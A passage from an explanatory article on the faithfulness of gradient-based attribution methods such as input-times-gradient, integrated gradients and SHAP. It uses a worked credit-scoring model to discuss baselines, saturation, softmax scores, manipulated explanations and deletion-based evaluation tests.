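The two networks therefore have the same outputs, slopes and accuracy (98.3%). The researchers argue that an explanation method should produce identical maps for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

The plain gradient necessarily passed, and so did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, which estimate the input patterns that activate a network's units. Input-times-gradient failed, as did integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation when they used zero as the reference. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was a black image, defined by the lowest pixel value in the data, because this value moved from 0 to −1 along with the pixels. PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from the way the data vary, also passed. SmoothGrad passed or failed depending on the method whose scores it averaged.

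The researchers then added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a constant. A uniform baseline could no longer match the shift, so integrated gradients failed even with a black image as the baseline. Finally, they designed a shift that would make input-times-gradient display a drawing of a cat. They calculated it by dividing the desired scores by the slopes and subtracting the input, and limited it to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit remained visible. The cat appeared in the maps from input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Only PatternAttribution was unaffected.

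A lender could use the same trick on the loan request. To get a score of −0.3 instead of −3.0, it would record only the amount above $18,000, which is $2,000 for this applicant, and lower the constant to 2.3. The researchers point out that a person would notice a cat in a picture of a digit, but it's unclear how anyone would catch such a manipulation in audio or text. It would be no easier to see in a list of credit factors.

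These failures occur partly because the baseline wasn't shifted along with the data. Zero means black in the first network and white in the second, so integrated gradients from zero compares the digit with two different images and should give two different answers. If the user adds the same shift to the baseline as to the data, the difference between them stays the same and integrated gradients passes all of these tests. Input-times-gradient has no baseline setting, so the user can correct the problem only by changing the data format.

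### Features with a value of zero

A feature whose value is 0 always gets an input-times-gradient score of 0, however steep its slope. Suppose the lender adds 0.3 points for each open non-card account, such as a car loan, and the average applicant has five. If our applicant has none, the score stays at −1.5. With five, it would have been 0, and the lender would have approved the loan. Having no such accounts lowers the score by 1.5 points compared with the average, as much as the inquiries do, but input-times-gradient attributes 0 to it.

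This also happens in a physical system where researchers know the true sensitivities. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a network trained to forecast the Lorenz system, three equations whose solution circles two lobes and switches between them unpredictably. Near the centre, where two of the variables are close to zero, tiny changes in them determine which lobe comes next. The plain gradient is largest there, but input-times-gradient gives these two variables small scores because their values are so small. Over 500 states, the signed scores from the plain gradient were almost uncorrelated with those from input-times-gradient and closely related methods.

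In lending, the zero attribution given to zero inputs matters most for people with thin credit files, who have few recorded accounts and therefore many zeros. Suppose someone with no cards, no other accounts and no inquiries earns $30,000 and asks to borrow $40,000. The extended model gives this person a score of −0.4, which means refusal. Input-times-gradient assigns −6.0 to the amount, +0.6 to income and 0 to everything else. Relative to the average applicant's score, the amount lowered this person's score by 3.0 points, the lack of accounts by 1.5 and the lower income by 0.6, while having no card debt raised it by 0.9 and having no inquiries by 0.5. Two open accounts would have been enough for approval.

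Missing values cause a similar problem. If a lender enters 0 for the utilisation of someone who has no cards, the model treats that person as having cards and owing nothing on them. This adds 0.9 points compared with the average, but input-times-gradient again gives utilisation a score of 0.

Models usually represent categorical inputs such as housing status with one-hot coding, which gives each category its own column containing 1 if it applies and 0 if not. Suppose a model adds 1 point for home owners and nothing for renters. Input-times-gradient then assigns a renter 0 for both columns, so housing appears irrelevant. An equivalent model could start with a constant 1 point higher and subtract 1 point for renters. It would make the same decisions, but input-times-gradient would assign the renter −1 for housing.

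Comparing the renter with the average applicant and adding up the columns removes the discrepancy. If 60% of applicants own their homes, housing contributes −0.6 in both models. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, also add up the columns to measure the total effect of race. They note that separate columns can give redundant reasons, such as attributing a person's low risk of lung cancer both to being a non-smoker and to not being a smoker.

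*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) avoids the coded columns by treating the coding step as part of the model and explaining the original features. This works for methods that only need the model's outputs, but not for gradient methods, because the model has no slope with respect to a category. For this reason, *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026), which analyses tables of clinical data, uses attention weights for categorical features. For numerical features, it multiplies the absolute slope by the feature's absolute value, so large values can still dominate and the scores don't show the direction of each effect.

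### Word embeddings

The zero point is harder to interpret in language models, where a token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions, uses this form of input-times-gradient by default because it takes little compute and is easy to analyse mathematically. If the gradient stays the same, doubling every number in a token's embedding doubles its score. The implied comparison is with an all-zero embedding, which need not correspond to any word.

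Other reference points exist, but none is obviously right. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers four for the language model RoBERTa: zeros, the token that marks a hidden word, the token that pads short texts, and the average of all embeddings. It states that attributions are reliable only if the reference point is appropriate.

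Another option is to leave out the multiplication. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) score a token by the largest change in the model's output that a small nudge of fixed size to the token's embedding could cause. When they tested their methods by removing tokens from the inputs of six language models, two of their three versions beat established gradient-based methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Those two versions also explain the whole predicted distribution or the model's confidence instead of one word's score, so we can't credit the result to the missing multiplication alone.

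Plain gradients are also biased. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applied two methods to classifiers of meaningless sequences of full stops and commas. The plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients was more balanced across positions but tended to favour full stops over commas.

Many language models also contain a step that makes the comparison with zero break down. Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling every number leaves the result the same. The sum of the input-times-gradient scores measures how the output responds when all the inputs grow or shrink in proportion. For layer normalisation this response is almost zero, and so is the sum. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that the total shrinks as it passes back through this step:

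total at the inputs = (1 − Var / (ε + Var)) × total at the outputs

Var is the variance of the inputs, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the total remains. Individual scores can still be large, but they cancel out when added. In one of the models Ali and colleagues tested, a classifier of digit images, the total of the scores tended to fall as the output rose.

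Their remedy is to treat the divisor and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. They tested it by starting with a blank film review and adding the words back in order of their scores. A good explanation quickly restores the model's original confidence. On one set of reviews, the remedy raised the result from 0.847 to 0.908, compared with 0.664 for a random order. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) made similar repairs to an image model and measured the damage from deleting the highest-scored parts of the picture first. Averaged over four datasets, input-times-gradient improved only from 37.0 to 38.1, compared with 26.9 for random deletion, and it got worse on X-rays. Correcting the total is therefore not enough to make the individual scores accurate, and the repaired method still multiplies by the input.

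### Comparison with absence

The main defence of input-times-gradient is that zero is the right baseline for measuring what a feature contributed by being present. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog points out that people routinely judge the features of a linear model by coefficient times value, which implies a baseline "with no features". It argues that people assign blame similarly, by considering whether the outcome would have changed without the supposed cause.

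The Lorenz experiment supports part of this defence. The researchers calculated the product of each variable and its slope directly from the equations, without using the network. The sizes of the network's input-times-gradient scores closely matched these products but poorly matched contributions measured from the system's average state. Input-times-gradient can therefore be accurate for the comparison it makes but a poor guide to a different one.

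Whether comparing with zero makes sense depends on the feature. For a yes-or-no feature such as a past bankruptcy, zero means that there was none. Zero inquiries is also a normal value, and a lender can reasonably ask how much four inquiries lower an applicant's score compared with none. But nobody applies for a loan of $0, and an age of zero would mean a newborn. The blog also advises choosing a baseline for which the model's prediction is nearly zero, so that the attribution scores reflect the input alone. The all-zero baseline in the credit model doesn't meet this condition, because a person with no income who requests no loan passes easily with a score of 5.

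Removing information can also push a model towards a particular answer. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes models that misclassify an input after parts of it are blanked out, even when the relevant parts remain. In one example, the blanks lead the model to predict "healthy". An attribution that compares the original input with a blanked-out version therefore partly measures the model's reaction to the blanks.

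### Standardised inputs

The usual remedy is to standardise each feature before training, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If a feature has weight w, average a and standard deviation s, its standardised value is (x − a)/s and the corresponding slope is w × s. Input-times-gradient then gives

w × s × (x − a)/s = w × (x − a)

The standard deviation cancels, so each feature's contribution is measured from its average. The refused applicant's contributions are then −1.8 for utilisation, −1.5 for inquiries, and 0 for both income and amount. Integrated gradients gives the same result in a linear model with the average applicant as the baseline. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* notes that normalising the data in this way would have kept many of the methods from failing in its experiments, but that other transformations could still make them fail.

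After standardising, a feature gets a score of 0 when it is at its average, rather than when it is zero. The $20,000 request is average, so it now scores 0, even though asking for $10,000 would have reversed the refusal. The lender also has to choose whose average to use and justify that group as the right comparison for a refusal. If the people it approves ask for $12,000 on average, using their average gives the request a score of −1.2. Rescaling the features to run from 0 to 1, another common step, puts zero at the lowest value in the data, so a data engineer may choose the baseline without realising it.

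An average baseline may also match no real case. In the Lorenz system, the average of all the states may be one that the system never reaches, and averaging a one-hot feature for home ownership can give 0.6, a value no applicant has. Methods such as expected gradients use many real cases as baselines instead. According to *FRInGe* (2026), this reduces the dependence on any one baseline, though the user still has to choose the cases.

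Different baselines can all be defensible because they suit different questions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes work by Mamalakis and colleagues on a network that estimated a year's global temperature from a map. With a baseline of zero, the attributions addressed why the estimate was 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and highlighted the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850 to 1880 climate as the baseline, they addressed why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans.

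Even with a sensible baseline, attributions can depend on the data format. Hwang and colleagues used SHAP, which compares each person with background data, to explain predictions of whether people earned more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature. The researchers then sorted ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. The model was the same, but age dropped to fifth place and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.37. They warn that a company could choose the ranges to hide its use of age.

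Standardising also doesn't make the slopes more informative. Katakam trained networks on standardised data with 20 features, only five of which affected the correct answer, which followed a linear rule. Input-times-gradient still assigned 30% of its total score to the 15 irrelevant features. Some of this may be accurate, since a network can learn to use noise and the benchmark judged the scores by the rule behind the data. But on the same networks, integrated gradients assigned these features only 25%, using the average as its baseline, and SHAP assigned them 16%. With standardised inputs, input-times-gradient also measures from the average, so it differs from integrated gradients because it takes the slope only at the input instead of all along the line from the average to the input.

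## What else can make a gradient miss what the decision rests on?

Standardising the inputs corrects the distances in input-times-gradient but does not change the slopes. A slope describes the model's behaviour very close to one applicant, but a decision can depend on its behaviour further away.

### Saturation

Suppose the lender decides that utilisation above 0.6 is no worse than 0.6, and replaces −3 × utilisation with −3 × min(utilisation, 0.6). The refused applicant, at 0.9, now loses 1.8 points for utilisation instead of 2.7, scores −0.6 and is still refused. A small change in utilisation around 0.9 does not change the score, so the slope is zero. Yet lowering utilisation to 0.3 would add 0.9 points and reverse the refusal.

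| | Slope at the applicant | Input-times-gradient | Integrated gradients from the average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.02 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Amount requested | −0.15 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Card utilisation | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Recent credit inquiries | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

This is called saturation. Utilisation has had its full effect, so its slope is zero. Standardising doesn't help, because any distance multiplied by zero is zero. The zero is correct for small changes, since an applicant who paid the cards down from 0.9 to 0.7 would gain nothing. But it is wrong as a measure of what utilisation contributed, and it gives no sign of a change that would have led to approval.

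Integrated gradients recovers utilisation's contribution. Along the line from the average applicant, utilisation rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The gradient with respect to utilisation is −3 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so it averages −1.5. Multiplying this by the change of 0.6 gives a contribution of −0.9.

Saturation is common in image networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened 30 photographs from black to full intensity and recorded the network's output for the top label. The output levelled off for all 30, in most cases by 20% of full intensity. In one photograph of a camera, the largest gradients were mostly at pixels to the left of and above the camera. Blacking out those areas slightly raised the probability of "reflex camera", from 0.994 to 0.997. The researchers suspect that gradients shrink once a network has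 learned a feature well and the input is far from the boundary between labels, which would make gradients least informative about the clearest decisions.

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) reports a more controlled test, using a network whose workings the researchers knew. With enough saturation, every input-times-gradient score became zero, while integrated gradients was much less affected.

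Flat stretches of the line can also distort the scores from integrated gradients. In the credit model, the flat half of the line adds nothing to any score for utilisation. But in an image network, the output can stay level while individual pixels still have large slopes, because positive and negative slopes cancel out. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured this on 2,500 photographs in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. In the Inception-v3 network, the output had on average made 90% of its total rise by 28% of the way along the line. But the scores from the remaining stretch were about 2.5 times as large in total as those from the stretch where the output rose. Leaving out the flat stretch made the scores less sensitive to noise and better at picking out pixels whose removal changed the output. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the output along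 the line before trusting the scores.

The straight path used by integrated gradients can also miss a feature altogether. *IG2* (2024) uses the function max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the input (3, 3), with a baseline of zero. The output is 3, and x₁ alone determines the output everywhere on the path, so both the gradient and integrated gradients assign x₂ zero. But if x₁ fell to 0, x₂ would keep the output at 2. Shapley values assign 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Similarly, if a credit model counted only the worse of two late payments, the attribution would leave out the other even if it was nearly as bad.

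### Steps and thresholds

Many lending rules are step functions. Suppose the lender restores the original utilisation term but replaces the inquiries term with a flat 2-point penalty for three or more inquiries. The refused applicant, who has four, still scores −1.5. With two inquiries, the score would be 0.5 and the lender would approve the loan. But the slope for inquiries is zero on both sides of the step, so input-times-gradient gives inquiries an attribution of 0.

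Integrated gradients also gives them 0, and completeness fails, as it does in tree ensembles. The average applicant scores 2.3, so the gap is 3.8 points, but the attributions add up to only 1.8. The completeness check shows that something is missing, but not which feature it belongs to. Shapley values need no extension to handle discontinuous functions, while for integrated gradients Miglani and colleagues mention one, Generalized Integrated Gradients, that covers certain discontinuous functions used in financial services.

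The decision is also a step function, so its gradient is zero for everyone who isn't exactly at the pass mark. A gradient can only explain some smoother quantity behind the decision, and someone has to choose that quantity.

### The score or the probability

Many models convert their score into a probability. With two outcomes, the usual conversion is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

By the chain rule, the slope of the probability is p × (1 − p) times the slope of the score. The refused applicant's original score of −1.5 corresponds to an approval probability of 0.18, so the factor is 0.15. All four slopes shrink by this same factor, which leaves both their ranking and the ranking by input-times-gradient unchanged.

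The factor differs between applicants, however. At a score of 6 it is only 0.0025, so every attribution for that applicant looks negligible, even though the slopes of the score are the same as for everyone else. Comparing the sizes of these attributions between applicants would mostly show how close each applicant's probability was to one half.

For integrated gradients, the factor changes along the line. This rescales all the attributions by the same proportion if the score is linear, but it can change each feature's share if the score is nonlinear, because slopes get more weight where the probability is near one half. In the saturated model, utilisation accounts for 37.5% of the gap in score between the average applicant and the refused one, but 35% of the gap in probability.

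With three or more outcomes, the choice can change the ranking even for the plain gradient. A network then usually has one score per outcome, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the slope of a probability, which can be written as

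slope of p₁ = p₁ × (slope of score 1 − average slope of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities)

So a feature affects an outcome's probability only if it moves that outcome's score by more or less than this average. Suppose a lender's network gives a 0.5 probability of refusal, 0.3 of referral to a member of staff and 0.2 of approval:

| | Slope of the refusal score | Slope of the referral score | Slope of the approval score | Slope of the refusal probability |
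|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan term | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Card utilisation | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.35 |

Lengthening the loan term raises all three scores equally, so it has no effect on the probabilities. But if we look only at the refusal score, the term appears to matter twice as much as utilisation.

### Altering the gradients without altering the predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turn this into a general argument against explaining a single class score. Take any classifier that uses softmax and add the same function g(x) to all its class scores. The probabilities don't change, because e^g(x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

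e^(score₁ + g) / Σ e^(scoreₖ + g) = e^(score₁) / Σ e^(scoreₖ)

Adding g changes the gradient of every class score by the gradient of g, which can be any smooth function. Someone could therefore give a class score almost any gradient without changing any prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradients of individual class scores may be uninformative about how the model tells classes apart, although much research on saliency maps relies on them.

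*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image network by adding the same term to every class score. The term depended strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. Heat maps meant to locate a football became badly distorted when they were computed from the class scores, but did not change when they were computed from the probabilities.

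Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the gradients of ordinary networks look informative because a class score also works as a rough measure of how typical the input is of its class. The gradient of a dog score would then show which changes would make a photograph look more like a typical dog, not what separates dogs from cats. They tested this by training networks on small photographs in 100 categories, with penalties that made the class scores a better or worse description of the data. Networks whose scores described the data better had gradients that were better at identifying unimportant pixels. These gradients even identified pixels that were unimportant to an ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. This would be surprising if gradients mainly reflected their own network's reasoning, though the other networks' gradients may simply have been less noisy.

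Ordinary training may not produce the gradients that the argument shows are possible. The argument also doesn't apply to the credit model, which has only one score. Adding a function to that score would change the probability of approval, and therefore some decisions.

Srinivas and Fleuret's second construction does apply. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000 × utilisation) to the credit score would change anyone's score by at most 0.001, but it could change the slope for utilisation by up to 10. A slope of −3 could become +7. The ripple would barely affect integrated gradients, because its rises and falls cancel out along the line.

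They advise avoiding tools that use the gradients of class scores or, failing that, using them only on models trained with such penalties. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but make an exception for methods that take slopes only at the input, because the factor p × (1 − p) can make those slopes vanish. Sundararajan and colleagues also found saturation in class scores, so avoiding probabilities doesn't fully solve that problem.

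Subtracting one outcome's score from another's avoids both difficulties, because the added function g cancels and no factor shrinks as the model becomes confident. It also addresses a more specific question, such as why the model favoured refusal over approval. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows that Grad-CAM, a method that makes heat maps from gradients at a network's inner layers, already does something similar when applied to probabilities. Its map for a class probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's map and the maps for the other classes.

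### Similar inputs with different explanations

In the saturated credit model, two applicants who are identical except for utilisations of 0.59 and 0.61 get scores that differ by 0.03 points. Input-times-gradient, however, attributes −1.77 to utilisation for the first applicant and 0 for the second. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, every unit that switches on or off creates a similar bend in the output. Sarpong and Commey explain that the output of such a network consists of flat pieces joined at their edges, so the slope is constant on each piece and jumps from one to the next.

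Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for such jumps in 512 correctly classified photographs. They made changes that were too small for people to see and that kept the predicted label the same, then compared the attributions before and after. For the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, random changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. Changes designed to disrupt the explanation altered the attributions far more. In one photograph of a lorry, they moved the focus of the map to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to disrupt.

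Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new explanation in advance. They altered one photograph until its map matched the map of another, so a photograph of a dog could be given the map of a photograph of a cat. They did this for six methods, including input-times-gradient and integrated gradients, using 100 images for each method. The predicted label never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001.

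Dombrowski and colleagues trace the effect to curvature. On a hiking map, the steepest way uphill is always at right angles to the contour line. If the contour bends sharply, a short walk along it changes the uphill direction a lot while the height stays the same. A network's output has contours too, and the gradient is the uphill direction. They prove that, for a network with smooth units, this direction can change by no more than the greatest curvature times the distance travelled along the contour.

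Ghorbani and colleagues defend the attribution methods despite their own result. They argue that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that the two maps differ because the network itself is fragile. For this reason, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to the usual tests, which treat two images as similar if they look alike. In one of their examples, noise that barely altered an image made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies. They propose comparing explanations only for inputs that also get similar outputs. This is a fair way to rank methods, but it does little to help an applicant whose main reason for refusal depends on a rounding difference, whether the network or the method is at fault.

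Credit models are probably less vulnerable than image networks to small input changes that alter the gradient. In a linear model, changing the input doesn't change the gradient at all. For a simple curved model, Ghorbani and colleagues calculate that the possible change in the gradient grows with the number of features, because the effects of many tiny input changes can add up. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, whereas a credit model may have a few dozen features. But their experiments used images, so they don't show how often the top reason would change on real credit data.

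### When the explainer has a stake

A lender has little reason to alter an applicant's data by invisible amounts, because it has easier ways to influence an explanation. It usually chooses the method, the output and the baseline, as well as the model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that models which agree on all the data can have very different explanations, because training doesn't determine the model's slopes in directions in which the data don't vary.

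*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that when the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests, no explanation is uniquely correct, so the explainer can produce one that the recipient can't contest, even without trying to defeat a particular method. An attribution is therefore weak evidence when a lender offers it in its own defence. Fixing the method, output and baseline before applications arrive would remove some of the lender's freedom, but the lender would still choose the model. An outside examiner who can run the model on altered inputs doesn't have to rely on the attribution.

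### Smoothing and robust training

One remedy, from Dombrowski and colleagues, is to replace each ReLU with softplus, a similar function with a rounded corner, and compute the explanation from this smoothed network. This largely restored the original maps of manipulated images, and it made manipulation harder even for an attacker who knew about the smoothing. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, but it takes a backward pass for each noisy copy, while the softplus method takes only one. But the explanation now describes the smoothed network, while the original still makes the decisions. In the saturated credit model, rounding the corner at 0.6 would give utilisation a small negative slope just above 0.6, where the real model's slope is zero.

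The other remedy is to train a network whose gradients are steadier, so that the explanation and the decision come from the same model. Adversarial training does this by training the network on inputs altered to mislead it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that the resulting maps concentrated on fewer pixels and changed less when noise was added to the image. But accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on a standard set of small photographs, and from 96.3% to 70.8% on a set of larger ones. The maps also changed more relative to changes in the network's output. Blurring one of the network's inner layers during training recovered some of this stability, but almost none of the lost accuracy. A lender whose model lost accuracy in this way would have steadier explanations but make more wrong decisions.

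Developers can also penalise curvature directly during training, but this takes about four times as long, according to Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026). They show that training in larger steps has a similar effect with almost no extra computation, because it favours flatter solutions. The improvement often doesn't carry over to explanations based on attention weights. None of these kinds of training changes what a gradient measures, so a steadier gradient can still be zero for a saturated feature.

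### Features that move together

A slope measures the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, but people's circumstances seldom change one at a time. Suppose the refused applicant owes $9,000 on cards with a total limit of $10,000, and takes out another card with a limit of $5,000. The application adds an inquiry, which lowers the score by 0.5, but the extra credit reduces utilisation from 0.9 to 0.6, which in the original model raises the score by 0.9. The score rises by 0.4 overall, although the slope for inquiries is negative. That slope correctly describes how the model responds to an inquiry alone, but this applicant is unlikely to change only that feature.

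Methods that compare the applicant with a baseline have a related problem, because they run the model on people who don't exist. Suppose a model uses years in work and years in the current job. The applicant has 2 and 2, and the baseline has 20 and 10. A Shapley calculation includes someone who has worked for 2 years but has been in the same job for 10. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to Shapley values and speculated that inputs unlike the training data could distort the scores. Integrated gradients avoids this impossible work history because it follows a straight line between the applicant and the baseline, with a midpoint of 11 years in work and 6 in the job. But the line still passes through unrealistic inputs, such as an applicant halfway between owning and not owning a home or, in image networks, an unnaturally dim photograph.

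Training does not ensure that a model behaves sensibly for inputs unlike the training data. Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary, because training determines that part. Finding those directions is difficult, and for one set of small colour photographs it took about 48 hours on four specialised processors.

### True to the model or true to the data

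Researchers who use Shapley values have been divided over the same difficulty. Calculating these values requires a way to fill in the features that are "missing" at each step. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of doing this. The interventional approach draws the missing values from the whole population, ignoring what is known about the person. The observational approach draws them from people who share the person's known features, so it avoids impossible combinations of features.

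Interventional and observational scores agree if the features are independent. Consider the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature has an average of 0, and an input of (1, 1, 1). The interventional scores are always 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ are always equal, the observational scores are 1, 2.5 and 2.5, because knowing either feature reveals the other.

The observational approach can even give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index was not an input, but it got a substantial observational score because it is correlated with waist measurement. Critics consider this enough to rule out the approach as an explanation of the model. Chen and colleagues think the approach has a use, because it could reveal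 that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they give a bank explaining refusals as a case for being true to the model. They trained a model of default on data from LendingClub, an online lender, and ranked each applicant's features by both approaches. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much more. But this result was close to guaranteed, because the interventional score in a linear model is exactly the change that comes from setting a feature to its average, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The test also assumed that applicants could change each feature separately.

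Their example of being true to the data comes from cancer research. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking found more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did, because the model used one gene from each correlated group and not others that were equally informative. Making the model spread its weight over correlated genes also improved the interventional ranking, which suggests that part of the dispute is about which model to train.

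*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) agrees about the two purposes but finds faults in both approaches when features are correlated. The interventional approach makes the model extrapolate into regions with little or no training data, while the observational approach can credit features that have no effect on the model. The paper suggests using causal knowledge, which a lender would have to get from outside the model.

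Gradients reflect how the model uses its inputs, so a feature that the model ignores has a gradient of zero, however closely it correlates with one that the model uses. If a lender drops a sensitive feature but keeps a close substitute, the gradient will correctly assign the effect to the substitute, but the scores won't show that it stands in for the sensitive feature.

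## How is faithfulness tested, and how do the methods score?

Researchers seldom know the correct attribution to compare a method's scores against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we already knew which features mattered to a model, we would not need a method to estimate this. People often ask experts whether the scores look right, or check whether several methods agree. Katakam calls both checks circular, because methods can agree and still misdescribe the model. Even for the credit model, whose weights we know, the right score for the loan request depends on what we take "relied on" to mean.

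Tests of faithfulness are indirect. Some remove the features that an attribution ranks highest and measure the effect on the model's output. Others randomize the model's parameters and check that the attribution changes. A third kind uses artificial cases in which researchers know in advance part of what the attribution should show.

### Deleting the highest-ranked features

A deletion test replaces the top-ranked features with a neutral value and runs the model again. The output should change a lot if the ranking is accurate. For the refused applicant, the tester would start with whichever feature supposedly lowered the score most:

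| Feature replaced | New score if replaced by the average | New score if replaced by zero |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −1.5 | −2.7 |
| Amount requested | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Card utilisation | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 0 | 0.5 |

Input-times-gradient ranks the amount first, while integrated gradients from the average applicant ranks utilisation first. Each method does better when the test uses that method's own reference point. If the tester replaces features with their averages, removing the amount leaves the score at −1.5 and removing utilisation reverses the refusal, which favours integrated gradients. If the tester replaces features with zeros, removing the amount raises the score most, which favours input-times-gradient.

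Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, ran deletion tests on a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s with almost perfect accuracy. They used the gradient of the network's error rather than of its output, and replaced the top 10% of pixels with the dataset's average value. Accuracy fell to 95.5% when they ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, to 74.1% when they kept its sign, and to 56.6% when they multiplied it by the pixel's value. Replacing a random 10% of pixels had almost no effect on accuracy.

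Multiplying a gradient by the input improves its score on this measure. But removing half the pixels in the same way lowered accuracy to 21.9%. Lost information alone would have lowered it only to 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, so the altered images must have resembled the other digit.

The choice of filler also affected the results. Subramanian and colleagues kept only the two highest-ranked of the 784 pixels, using the signed gradient. Accuracy was 99.5% when they filled the rest of the image with the average value and 78.7% with the minimum. With the maximum, the pattern reversed, and removing the pixels ranked unimportant did more harm than removing those ranked important.

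### Infidelity scores

A deletion test checks only the order of the features. Infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also checks the numbers. The tester changes the input by random amounts, uses the attribution to predict the effect on the output, and averages the squared errors:

infidelity = average over changes I of (Σᵢ Iᵢ × scoreᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here Iᵢ is the amount subtracted from feature i, and a lower result is better. If the tester lowers the refused applicant's utilisation by 0.6, the score rises from −1.5 to 0.3, so the bracket equals −1.8. The plain gradient gives 0.6 × −3 = −1.8, which is exactly right, as it would be for any other change to the inputs because the model is linear. Input-times-gradient gives 0.6 × −2.7 = −1.62.

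The result changes if the tester sets features to zero and uses their scores directly as the predictions. Setting utilisation to zero changes the output by 2.7 points, which matches the input-times-gradient score but not the slope of −3. So a low infidelity shows that an attribution predicts the kind of change the tester chose, but the attribution may predict other kinds badly.

### Removing features and retraining

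A network can also misclassify altered inputs simply because they look unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect with a network that classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

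Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), therefore works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A good attribution should remove the useful information, so lower accuracy is better. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each condition and compared the methods with two rankings that ignore the network, a random one and one from a simple edge detector. These are the results after removing 90% of the pixels from two sets of photographs, one of birds and one of food:

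| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on food |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Plain gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.4% | 8.3% |

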